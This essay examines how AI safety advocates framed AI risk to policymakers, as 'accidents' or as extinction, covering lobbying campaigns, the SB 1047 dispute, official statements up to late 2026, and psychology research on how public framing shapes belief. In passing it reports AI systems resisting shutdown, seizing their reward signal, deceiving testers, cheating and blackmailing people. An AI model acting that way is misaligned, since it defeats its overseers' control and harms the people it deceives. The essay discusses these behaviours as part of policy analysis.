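One commenter predicted that advocates would end up in a "motte-and-bailey", in which an arguer makes a bold claim, retreats to a safe one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenger has gone. Here the safe claim is that accidents are worth preventing, and the bold claim is Bostrom's account of superintelligence. The commenter wrote that advocates would get fewer funny looks, but only by muddling the two. The criticism fits an advocate who wins support for "accident prevention" from people thinking about cars and then uses it for work on superintelligence, but not one who describes the whole scale, from cars to superintelligence, in the same speech.

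Another commenter worried that roboticists could relabel their work on preventing robot crashes as AI safety to attract funding, as chemists had relabelled theirs when nanotechnology became fashionable. A student who signed up for an AI safety class then wouldn't know whether it covered robot accidents or controlling a superintelligence. Sharkey thought few people would confuse the two. He was more worried that work on general AI would get too little funding, and thought this more likely if advocates marketed the work separately, because funders disliked it. If everything was called AI safety, some of the money for present-day systems might go to work on general AI. Either outcome is possible, and which one happens probably depends on whether grantmakers know the difference.

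One commenter objected to the word itself because an accident sounds like a one-off departure from normal operation, whereas advocates fear systems that do harm by operating normally. The commenter described the core idea as being that any known way of specifying what a system should do will turn out badly if an advanced AI follows it thoroughly. Sharkey replied that "poor design" covers more than software bugs, and that even a better theory of how an AI should decide has to end up in code. Sharkey is right about the definition, since it covers the office robot that switches off its own camera, even though nothing has broken. But a minister who hears "accident" won't have read the definition, and may ask for more testing and backup systems when the problem is the system's goal.

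Others pointed out that the term "AI accidents" doesn't convey how large a disaster could be. They suggested "global catastrophic AI accidents" and "permanent loss of control of a hostile AI system", but someone objected that the second phrase invited the science-fiction reading. It is hard for a short phrase to convey how bad the outcome could be without provoking the reaction Sharkey wanted to avoid.

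### When a small accident is a warning

The definition of an accident doesn't imply that small accidents will come before large ones, although putting them all on one scale suggests it. Small accidents can warn of a large one only if a milder version of the same failure appears in weaker systems and people have enough time to notice it and respond.

Suppose AI systems start deceiving their testers when they reach 80 on some scale of capability, and at 100 can cause a catastrophe by deceiving people. If capability rises by 5 points a year, there will be four years of lesser deceptions to study. If it rises from 70 to 110 in a month at a steady pace, there will be about two weeks. And if systems behave perfectly until they reach 100, there will be no warning, however slowly capability rises. All three cases fit the accident framing, but only the first gives a government time to legislate.

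The funder Open Philanthropy used the word "accident" without promising that there would be any warning. An early GiveWell page, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was about a particular kind of accident risk. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published shortly before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", divided the main dangers into misuse and accidents, and wrote that either could be a global catastrophe.

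Karnofsky thought that these risks didn't apply to the AI systems of 2016. For example, he thought a system might not seize control of its own reward signal and keep people from shutting it down until it was quite sophisticated. He also expected some harmful behaviour to appear only in complicated real situations, not in tests. He thought changes such as unemployment were relatively likely to "develop gradually, with opportunities to respond", and that accidents were less gradual.

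He had a reason unrelated to his reputation to be careful with public warnings. He believed that publicity about AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media portrayals, and that these could lead to premature or harmful regulation. An advocate with that worry would speak mildly even to officials who were eager to hear about extinction.

Staff at Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, weren't committed to the word "accident" either. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), a public talk by the programme officer in charge of this area, sorted the dangers into "misalignment" and "strategic" risks. Dewey gave the talk in the same year that Sharkey was recommending "accidents" to advocates.

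### From catastrophe to car crashes

In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the national security site Lawfare, that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become "a prevailing approach in the field". They wanted to add structural risk, meaning harm that comes from how a technology changes people's incentives. For example, European railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, but some historians argue that they helped to cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

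AI could affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it helps one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country may feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. Small accidents wouldn't give warning of this, because no system has to fail for it to happen.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also returned to the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected her early enough to stop, but engineers had disabled its emergency brake because they feared it would brake too readily and look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what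 triggered the slide.

Their typical accident was a collision involving a self-driving car, and they didn't mention extinction or superintelligence. Dafoe had defended concern about existential risk by name in 2016, and a change of subject explains its absence here at least as well as a softer tone for a policy audience. They were criticising the accident framing as too narrow, and they used an example as alarming as nuclear war.

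Two years later, *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), presented the framing to Washington policymakers in terms that were easy to picture. Toner had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures on whose board she sits. The vocabulary could have reached CSET through her, though the brief credits its three types of failure to DeepMind's safety team.

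Each type comes with invented scenarios that use technology available in 2021 or soon after. A system fails in "robustness" when unusual inputs confuse it. In one scenario, driverless taxis mistake Bruce Springsteen's face on a bus advertisement for a pedestrian, brake hard, and cause thousands of collisions. A system fails in "specification" when it pursues the wrong goal. A chip factory tells its software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line, and the software melts the machines that make the chips, so the packaging line never starts. A system fails in "assurance" when people can't monitor or control it. Ambulance dispatchers watch an AI send patients to a few overwhelmed hospitals and don't intervene, because its odd decisions have always turned out well in the past.

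Arnold and Toner expected warning signs. They wrote that AI accidents were "already happening", that they would become far more common and destructive without action, and that the government should collect reports of accidents and near misses, as it does for aviation. They also compared the spread of AI to that of electric light, which took 45 years from Edison's patent to reach half of American homes. The comparison describes gradual adoption, which is separate from how fast AI's capabilities grow.

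Their scenarios are less reassuring than the policy. The chip factory's software destroys the machines shortly after managers first switch it on, with no near miss to report. In another scenario, a missile-defence system mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for an attack and fires interceptors, and Chinese commanders order a retaliatory strike. Reporting near misses works well in aviation because there are many flights and everyone else can learn from a crash. It would be far less useful against an accident that is among the first of its kind and leaves nobody to investigate it.

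The brief doesn't mention superintelligence, except perhaps in a remark that an AI system might learn to resist control. Arnold and Toner limited themselves to existing or imminent technology, so we can't infer from the omission what they believed about later technology.

CSET has since published *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which draws on hundreds of reports of real "AI incidents" to explain how harm comes about. This is a sensible way to study harms that happen repeatedly, but there are no incident reports of kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

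The word "accident" has lost some of its meaning. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues treated a badly specified objective as a central example of an accident. But an article in HSToday, a homeland-security magazine, argues that attention must move beyond "accidents and misuse" to how AI systems make decisions, since their objectives may be badly specified or wrongly learned. If a writer on security can think that accidents don't include badly specified objectives, officials who agree to prevent accidents may not have agreed to work on that problem.

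### Krueger's case against the split

In January 2023 the machine-learning researcher David Krueger asked colleagues to stop dividing AI dangers into accidents and misuse. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) argues that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger wrote that "misuse" suggests a supervillain, and that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, because it suggests nobody could have predicted the harm. He thought the distinction had probably been a useful simplification in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and objected mainly to treating the two categories as the only ones.

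Several readers replied that people often get blamed for accidents. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, cited Boeing, which people held responsible for the 737 MAX crashes, and thought that "structural", not "accident", was the word that excused individuals. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, pointed out that a presidential commission on "the accident at Three Mile Island" had assigned plenty of blame. But one commenter noted that road-safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it sounds like an excuse. Rob Bensinger thought the problem was that "accident" sounds minor, since people also use it for breaking a plate.

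Byrnes needed a way to tell newcomers that an AI might kill everyone even though the people who switched it on didn't want that. He found that they kept assuming he meant deliberate misuse, even after he had corrected them many times, because a machine acting against its makers' wishes struck them as science fiction. An advocate who says "accident" to correct this mistake has an innocent reason, and is insisting on the stranger claim rather than retreating from it. Byrnes conceded that the two categories leave gaps. If two countries fight a war with AI systems that follow their orders, and humanity dies in the crossfire, that is neither an accident nor misuse in his sense.

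Krueger's argument also suggests that early warnings help only if someone who receives them is free to slow down. If developers already know about a danger and press on because their rivals do, another small failure may not change their behaviour. Uber's car detected the pedestrian in time but still killed her, because the engineers had a reason to leave the brake off.

### Accidents in current advocacy

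Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied the US Congress, and he combined the accident framing with open talk of an intelligence explosion. In a 2025 appeal for funds, he wrote that the group's model law would catch many of the flaws most likely to cause "accidental catastrophic harm" in the next few years. The law would require independent audits of the most advanced systems and let a government office block a release, so it wouldn't depend on a small disaster happening first. But Green-Lowe justified the group's work in Congress partly by saying he expected staff there to ask for its advice "after a warning shot", which assumes a disaster small enough to survive.

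The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, now gives the public advice that keeps much of Sharkey's method without using his term. Its *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting from shared values, since nobody wants a car that blows up, and then pointing to real incidents. Its examples include AI systems that blackmailed people despite safety training, and frauds that used deepfakes to trick executives. The frauds are misuse, so this scale is broader than Sharkey's. The guide says it is then "a small step" to the greater dangers of future systems.

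But the same page tells people to replace the jargon "existential risk" with "human extinction", and to say plainly that AIs far smarter than humans may arrive soon and that there is a good chance nobody will be able to control them. The Center for AI Safety thus recommends naming extinction, whereas Sharkey wanted a phrase that would get it onto the agenda without anyone having to say it. The page uses the incidents to make its argument believable, and doesn't promise that smaller ones will come before larger ones. It also says that the expected arrival of advanced AI has moved from decades away to potentially years, which would leave governments less time to learn from small failures than Obama had in mind.

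## Whether blunt warnings lose lawmakers

When Sharkey recommended the phrase "AI accidents" in 2017, he was guessing that an official who raised extinction in front of superiors would risk ridicule. Hardly any safety advocates had checked whether this was true. In spring 2023 Akash Wasil, who was working at the Center for AI Safety, asked other people in AI governance about approaching Congress. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and a few had, but not about AI risk. One fairly prominent specialist told him not to try.

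Akash went anyway, and held 50 to 70 meetings that May and June. He describes them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a written dialogue with hath on LessWrong.

### Wasil's meetings in Washington

Wasil had half expected people to laugh off the risk of extinction as science fiction. Most staffers had no settled opinion and were eager for someone to explain basics such as what a large language model is. Many could see how AI might threaten global security. Some said they worried about something like Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

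Wasil pointed out that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, so he gave more weight to what they did afterwards. Some introduced him to colleagues or sent him work their offices were drafting, and he met two members of Congress. About one office in ten was considering a leading role in AI legislation. He counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with a bill. Many others seemed sincerely concerned and said they were glad somebody was working on it, but had no plans to do anything themselves.

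These meetings were a weak test of bluntness, because Wasil usually listed loss of control and superintelligence among other dangers and rarely made them his main point. He didn't hide them, and he wrote that he would emphasise them more if he did it again. Staffers tolerated his mentions of extinction, but we can't tell from his account how they would have reacted if he had talked about little else.

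Much of the pressure he felt to be indirect came from other advocates. He thought some of them really would lose influence in Washington if they said everything they believed, but he was surprised at how strongly their culture discouraged it.

Halfway through Wasil's trip, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that he had helped draft. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of leading AI companies signed it. He could cite it in meetings from then on.

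### A pledge with "extinction" in it

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, has used the same statement far more systematically. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez began approaching British politicians in September 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Her account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. She spoke to politicians directly in 126 of them and only to their staff in the other 14. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, peers 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 per cent.

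She asked each politician to support a short statement. It opens by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

The first staffers and MPs to see ControlAI's statement all told its campaigner that "nobody will add their name" to a text containing the word "extinction". At times she believed them, but ControlAI kept the word. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, according to an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author, both members of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community. They put the conversion rate at about 48.5 per cent, counting only politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting.

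The rate had been lower at the start, at one in three according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). García Martínez later wrote that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to go first. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to colleagues and the campaign spread partly by itself. Her pitch also improved with practice, and AI was in the news more. Introductions may also have brought her people who already leaned her way, so the rise doesn't mean the average politician had become easier to persuade.

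García Martínez is blunt about extinction, but she starts by showing politicians the 2023 statement and letting them read the names of the signatories. These include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Then she explains what worries these people. If she opened by asserting the risk herself, she explains, the politician would ask "How so?", and she would have to prove it as a stranger from a small campaign group. In Hollander's terms, she has no credit of her own in Parliament, so she relies on the signatories'. Hobbhahn got academics to listen by leaving extinction until late in the conversation, whereas she brings it up early in the words of people her listeners already respect.

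Likewise, a politician who signs the pledge agrees that eminent people have warned about extinction, which anybody can look up. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could sign in good faith if they considered superintelligence a security threat and wanted regulation. The pledge's success is some evidence about how politicians react to the word "extinction". It is almost no evidence about how they react to warnings of a fast takeoff, because the pledge doesn't mention how quickly AI might go from human level to superintelligence.

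### What the signatures are worth

The evaluators have close ties to the campaign. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The evaluators disclose all this and list several weaknesses in their analysis.

Unlike most of their colleagues, the politicians ControlAI met had agreed to a meeting about AI risk. The evaluators calculate that the 125 signatories are about 8.9 per cent of all British parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400. They report a little over 160 meetings, so ControlAI had met at most about one in eight. There is little reason to expect 48.5 per cent of the rest to sign, since those who ignored ControlAI's emails probably include most of the people who would have found the subject ridiculous.

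lgonza and the co-author compare the campaign with eight others in Britain. They calculate that ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three staff, slightly faster than the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership that signed up 87 MPs in about a year. But the People's Pledge figure counts only MPs. ControlAI's 125 include 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. That leaves about 46 MPs out of 650, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that looks only half as fast in the evaluation, won 192 MPs in five and a half years, which is also 35 a year. Matching Zero Hour is still impressive for a group that began with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject, but it's a more ordinary achievement than the headline figure suggests.

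It is also debatable how much a signature commits a politician to. The evaluators consider the pledge a fairly demanding request because it publicly calls for controversial regulation of a technical subject. But it names no bill, and signatories don't have to vote for anything or spend any more time on AI. In February 2026, 33 MPs signed a motion asking the government to restrict AI chatbots that might harm people's mental health. Evidently a few dozen MPs will sign something critical of AI whether or not it mentions extinction.

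ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists some well-known supporters, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. The evaluators found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between serving ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, but only about one with ControlAI. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, since ControlAI was targeting Parliament. That focus limits what we can learn from the campaign about Sharkey's worry, which concerned people inside a ministry. A backbencher has more freedom to take up an odd cause than an official, who has to defend it to a minister.

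Some supporters have gone further than signing. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes a bill that ControlAI wrote and Sobel introduced to prevent the development of superintelligence, and notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that by March the organisation had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, and that its work had led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

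Politicians signed ControlAI's blunt statement, though some people had said none would. ControlAI never offered them a milder version, so nobody knows whether a milder version would have won more signatures or fewer.

### Soares's case for candour

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of MIRI urged people who work on AI policy to say what they actually believe. He wrote it in mid-2025, shortly before he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that listeners will treat extinction as embarrassing if the speaker does, and are more likely to treat it as an obvious and serious problem if the speaker presents it that way.

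Soares described a dinner in late 2024 with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but they softened their message, and the boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI would start improving itself and wipe out humanity, perhaps beginning within three years.

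His other evidence was the reaction to the book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they didn't have time. Other responses were more mixed. Most famous people who got an unsolicited email didn't answer, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none had been willing to do so in public.

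That difference between private and public praise suggests that respectability pressure affects politicians too. They may be happy to hear a blunt warning but fear the consequences of repeating it. An advocate could then lose nothing by being candid in a private meeting, but still struggle to find a sponsor for a bill with "extinction" in its first paragraph.

Soares used "courage" to mean naming what you think is the real problem, not being rude or sounding certain. His examples of cowardice included someone who fears superintelligence but talks to officials about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because that topic seems more acceptable. This is a change of emphasis under the distinctions used earlier, but Soares thought it did harm because it uses up the official's attention, makes the speaker seem evasive, and leaves the official with the wrong idea of what to fix.

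### The quarrel over SB 1047

Soares disagreed most sharply with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. During the drafting, Soares advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand rules strong enough to prevent it, but they didn't take this advice. Legislators weakened the bill further and passed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

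The friend concluded that Soares had been badly wrong, and that the bill had been slightly too controversial and a little more watering down might have saved it. Soares concluded that the bill had been too timid. He cited Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance, who said it would protect established companies from new competitors. Soares thought these remarks showed that politicians believed they were arguing about an ordinary industry, because nobody had told them plainly that this one might kill everyone. He added that if you believe it might, but ask only for annual reports, people will wonder what you are really after.

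The veto doesn't settle the matter, because each of them would have expected it. Soares admitted as much. The remarks by Cruz and Vance aren't much better evidence, since a politician who dislikes regulation would probably say the same about a stronger bill.

One commenter asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. It wouldn't have been the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had told the drafters his version would be *less* likely to pass, though he conceded that he might be remembering this in his own favor. He had expected it to do more for the public conversation and, if it passed, more good in practice. So he and the drafter disagreed partly about what the bill was for. Caution made sense if the aim was to get a modest safety law past a governor, because losing a few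 moderate supporters could defeat it. But a bill that hardly mentioned the danger was a poor way to teach politicians about it.

The friend said the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what people would tolerate in Washington. But the friend cautioned, in a caveat Soares put in a footnote, that having seen courage work in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023. AI had improved a great deal in between, and many more people had used it.

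### Honest people with milder views

Several people who replied to Soares agreed that people should be honest but doubted that honesty would make everyone sound like him. One put the risk of disaster closer to 25 per cent than 90, and worried that some ways of stopping AI development would leave the world worse off. This person couldn't honestly tell an official that the whole thing is ridiculous and should stop, unless they also explained what kind of stop they meant. A listener might mistake that qualification for timidity, even though it would be what the speaker believed.

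Another commenter thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious, because people then feel they have no room to disagree. A third warned about Pascal's mugging, the argument that a danger deserves attention even if it's very unlikely. Listeners have learned to ignore anybody who argues this way, and it had also put off some of Hobbhahn's academics. Soares agreed, and thought this was a problem with hedging. People who think the risk is large often present it as a small risk with huge stakes to sound more moderate, and so make the argument that listeners are most practised at ignoring.

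An organiser at PauseAI, a protest movement, once believed in recruiting people who disliked AI for any reason and letting them come to worry about extinction later, but has since given up on this approach. The organiser persuaded the administrators of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with some 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but got no response. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. PauseAI now tries to mention extinction in everything it does. One organiser's disappointments are weak evidence, and the artists may just not have cared for PauseAI. But a milder message can fail too, and people tend to forget this when they count only the audiences that a blunt one would lose.

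### What a fair test would need

To measure the penalty for bluntness, someone would have to randomly give similar politicians different messages, such as warnings about extinction, losing control of AI, or existing harms. Neither ControlAI's campaign nor Soares's anecdotes include such a comparison. Field's small experiment did randomise what people read, but most of them were academics.

Lawmakers are hard to experiment on because there are so few of them. Suppose ControlAI had tossed a coin before each briefing and shown half the politicians a version of the pledge without the word "extinction". Suppose also that 48.5 per cent would sign one version and 38.5 per cent the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, the number of politicians who must see each version is

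n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.485 × 0.515 + 0.385 × 0.615) / 0.10² ≈ 380.

That makes 760 politicians in all, more than the entire House of Commons. Detecting a difference of 20 points would take only about 90 politicians per version, or 180 in all. ControlAI held nearly that many meetings, so it could have come close to detecting a large penalty but would probably have missed a moderate one. The politicians would also talk to one another, so some who had seen the mild version would soon hear about the blunt one.

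Large surveys are easier to run with the public than with lawmakers. But a voter risks nothing by agreeing with an alarming text in an online survey, while a politician may have to defend it to colleagues and journalists. A survey of the public could therefore show which words alarm or bore people and still be a poor guide to what a minister will put in a speech.

### How officials had come to talk by late 2026

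The White House set aside worries about superintelligence in 2016, but by 2025 some politicians were speaking very differently. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told a security conference in Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". He cited an international scientific report on AI safety led by Bengio. ControlAI had been briefing backbenchers for only a few months by then.

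Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on a congressional committee, opened a hearing with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about a "rogue AI army". thezvi's blog post *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes Peter Wildeford's description of the scene. At the same hearing, Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran asked about takeoff, though he didn't use the word, when he raised the strategic surprise that might follow if AI took over AI research.

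*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) summarises the evidence that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, gave to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November 2026. He warned that AI was advancing towards systems that "could build themselves without human control", and called this a dangerous tipping point. He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to put this at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027.

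Burnham also had the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced systems, publish a letter it had sent him. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the institute's leaders as writing that progress could now be extremely quick, and that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". They said they were highly uncertain. Still, the lack of warning is the feature of a fast takeoff that matters most to a government, and its own researchers had raised it with the prime minister, who then made it public. Obama, by contrast, had assumed in 2016 that people would see general AI coming.

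Burnham talked about machines that improve themselves, but neither he nor the summary of his evidence mentioned extinction. ControlAI's pledge mentions extinction but not speed, so it is hard to attribute his wording to ControlAI, although it had briefed the Prime Minister's office at some point before May 2026. Burnham credited conversations with the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies. He had just spoken to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and to Dario Amodei, who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" ten years earlier.

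American advocates had also become less guarded. In September 2026 a coalition of organisations wrote to Senate leaders that advanced AI posed "plausibly existential risks to humanity" (ARI, 2026). The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter, whose signatories included Consumer Reports, best known for its product tests, and the Institute for Family Studies. They cited whistleblowers' accounts and a summer of incidents involving AI agents.

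Bills in Congress also became bolder. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a Republican senator's bill for an AI "kill switch". By December there were three detailed proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

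Senators told Stanciuc's publication in September that none of the bills they were discussing was about to move. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Wasil had noted in 2023 that Congress rarely passes anything, for fairly mundane reasons, so the delay isn't good evidence that blunt language put legislators off. The bills don't show that it won them over either, since proposing a ban that will never come to a vote carries fairly little political risk.

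### A wrong model or a different audience

Advocates who expected blunt warnings to fail may have misjudged politicians all along, or politicians may have changed. Most of the evidence for the first explanation dates from 2023 or later. Wasil found staffers open-minded in the spring of 2023, and Soares found them receptive when he began meeting them that summer. By then, ChatGPT had made AI a subject that every office wanted explained. There is no comparable series of blunt meetings from 2014 or 2016. White House officials in 2016 thought general AI was decades away, so a bolder advocate would still have had to persuade them that it could come sooner.

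The audience probably changed. One of Soares's critics attributed the shift in Washington almost entirely to better AI. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links lawmakers' fear that developers will lose control of their models to recent cyber incidents. García Martínez says her campaign benefited from the spread of deepfakes and the visible pace of progress. Soares thought that experiments in which AI systems cheated or avoided being shut down had mattered at least as much as raw capability, and he also gave some credit to the people who took these results to Congress. These explanations are compatible, since advocates could not show senators an AI system that resists being shut down until one existed, and senators might never have heard of it if advocates had not told them.

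The idea of a weirdness budget holds up better against this evidence than the advice people drew from it. Wildeford argued that an odd claim uses up much of the budget partly because few people believe it. Once Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies had signed a warning about extinction, the same claim should have used up less, and ControlAI's experience suggests that it did. The staffers who told García Martínez that nobody would sign may have understood how politicians treat strange claims but not realized that this one had become less strange.

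That kind of estimate can easily go out of date. An advocate who leaves out extinction to avoid ridicule never learns whether anyone would have ridiculed them, and a polite meeting seems to confirm the choice. The guests could have left Soares's dinner with that impression if the official had kept quiet.

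## How public framing can change private belief

An advocate who gives the mild version of a talk for five years may stop believing the strong version. Psychologists have found several ways this could happen. Their experiments used mostly students as participants, and none studied AI safety advocates. The results can suggest which kinds of outreach might change an advocate's beliefs, and by how much, but not whether any advocate's beliefs have changed.

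### Describing a stranger to someone who likes him

In 1978 the psychologists Higgins and Rholes published an experiment on an effect they called "saying is believing". Participants read about a man whose behaviour could be called either adventurous or reckless, then described him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. They wrote kinder descriptions for an audience that liked him. When they later tried to recall the original text, their memories were skewed in the same direction as their descriptions, even after two weeks.

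Knowing what an audience thinks may be enough to bias memory. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) describe an experiment in which people read arguments for and against lowering the voting age, supposedly to prepare a speech for a contest. A week later, the participants remembered more of the points that fit the views of the contest's sponsor. But Higgins and Rholes found no bias among people who expected to write a message but never did.

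Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, looked for the limits of the effect. They had 65 students in Cologne read a text about a man called Michael, then describe him so that another volunteer, Armin, could pick him out from 30 others. An experimenter mentioned in passing that Armin either liked or didn't like Michael. Ten minutes after writing their descriptions, the students learned whether Armin had identified Michael, then tried to recall the original text word for word. Two coders rated how favourable each recollection was, from −5 to +5.

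| What the students heard | Armin likes Michael | Armin dislikes Michael |
|---|---|---|
| Armin identified Michael | 0.84 | −0.63 |
| Armin failed to identify him | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The students had slanted their descriptions towards Armin's opinion in both cases, but their memories shifted the same way only when the description seemed to have worked. In a second experiment, the memory bias disappeared when the audience belonged to a different social group. The bias was stronger in people who trusted the audience's judgement of others. Echterhoff and colleagues concluded that people come to remember things as they described them when they feel they share a view of the world with the listener. Someone who slants a message only to be polite shouldn't be affected much.

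"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" met these conditions fairly well. Machine-learning researchers wrote it for their own profession, and Amodei found the response warmer than he had expected. An advocate who privately thinks members of Parliament know nothing about AI is better protected against a change in belief.

But the students had no opinion of Michael before they heard Armin's opinion of him. Amodei and Steinhardt had been arguing with MIRI about AI risk since 2013 at the latest, and Yudkowsky had defended fast takeoff in 2008. The effect is more plausible for someone who first thinks hard about takeoff while preparing a talk for sceptics than it is for them. The effect is also on memory of a short text, and an advocate who misremembers an argument about takeoff can look it up again.

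### Lying for one dollar or twenty

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) studied what happens to people's private opinions when they have to say the opposite. They gave students some very dull tasks, then paid some of them either one dollar or twenty dollars to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable.

Afterwards the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had really been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance* reports that those who hadn't lied gave an average of −0.45. The students who got twenty dollars rated the tasks only 0.4 points higher, while those who got one dollar rated them 1.8 points higher. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two inconsistent thoughts. Twenty dollars was a good enough reason to lie, but the students who lied for one dollar had no such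 excuse, and could feel better by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

If this is right, advocates who soften their message for a large grant would probably keep their private views, while those who soften it for a slightly friendlier meeting would probably change them. Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. They told some people to write an essay against their own opinion, and asked others to write the same essay but reminded them that they could refuse. People who write it freely have less of an excuse, so they would be expected to change their minds more.

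*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. Its design was based on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had found a very large effect with ten people per group. In nearly every laboratory, the unwelcome essay was an argument for raising the university's tuition fees. The table shows how much students agreed with the policy afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 9, and how much their agreement had changed since a survey at least a week earlier.

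| Essay | Agreement afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| For the policy, with a reminder that they could refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| For the policy, without the reminder | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| On another subject | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Writing the essay reduced the students' opposition to the policy by about half a point, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, but they still strongly opposed it. How much freedom they had made no difference.

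Critics replied that the students who got no reminder had felt fairly free anyway, so the two groups were too similar. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) accepts that this is possible, but identifies nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory even though their "unfree" groups had felt even freer. Most of the earlier studies had fewer than 25 people in each group, which makes their large effects hard to trust. Sleegers and colleagues think this way of producing cognitive dissonance is unreliable, but they don't think they have disproved the theory.

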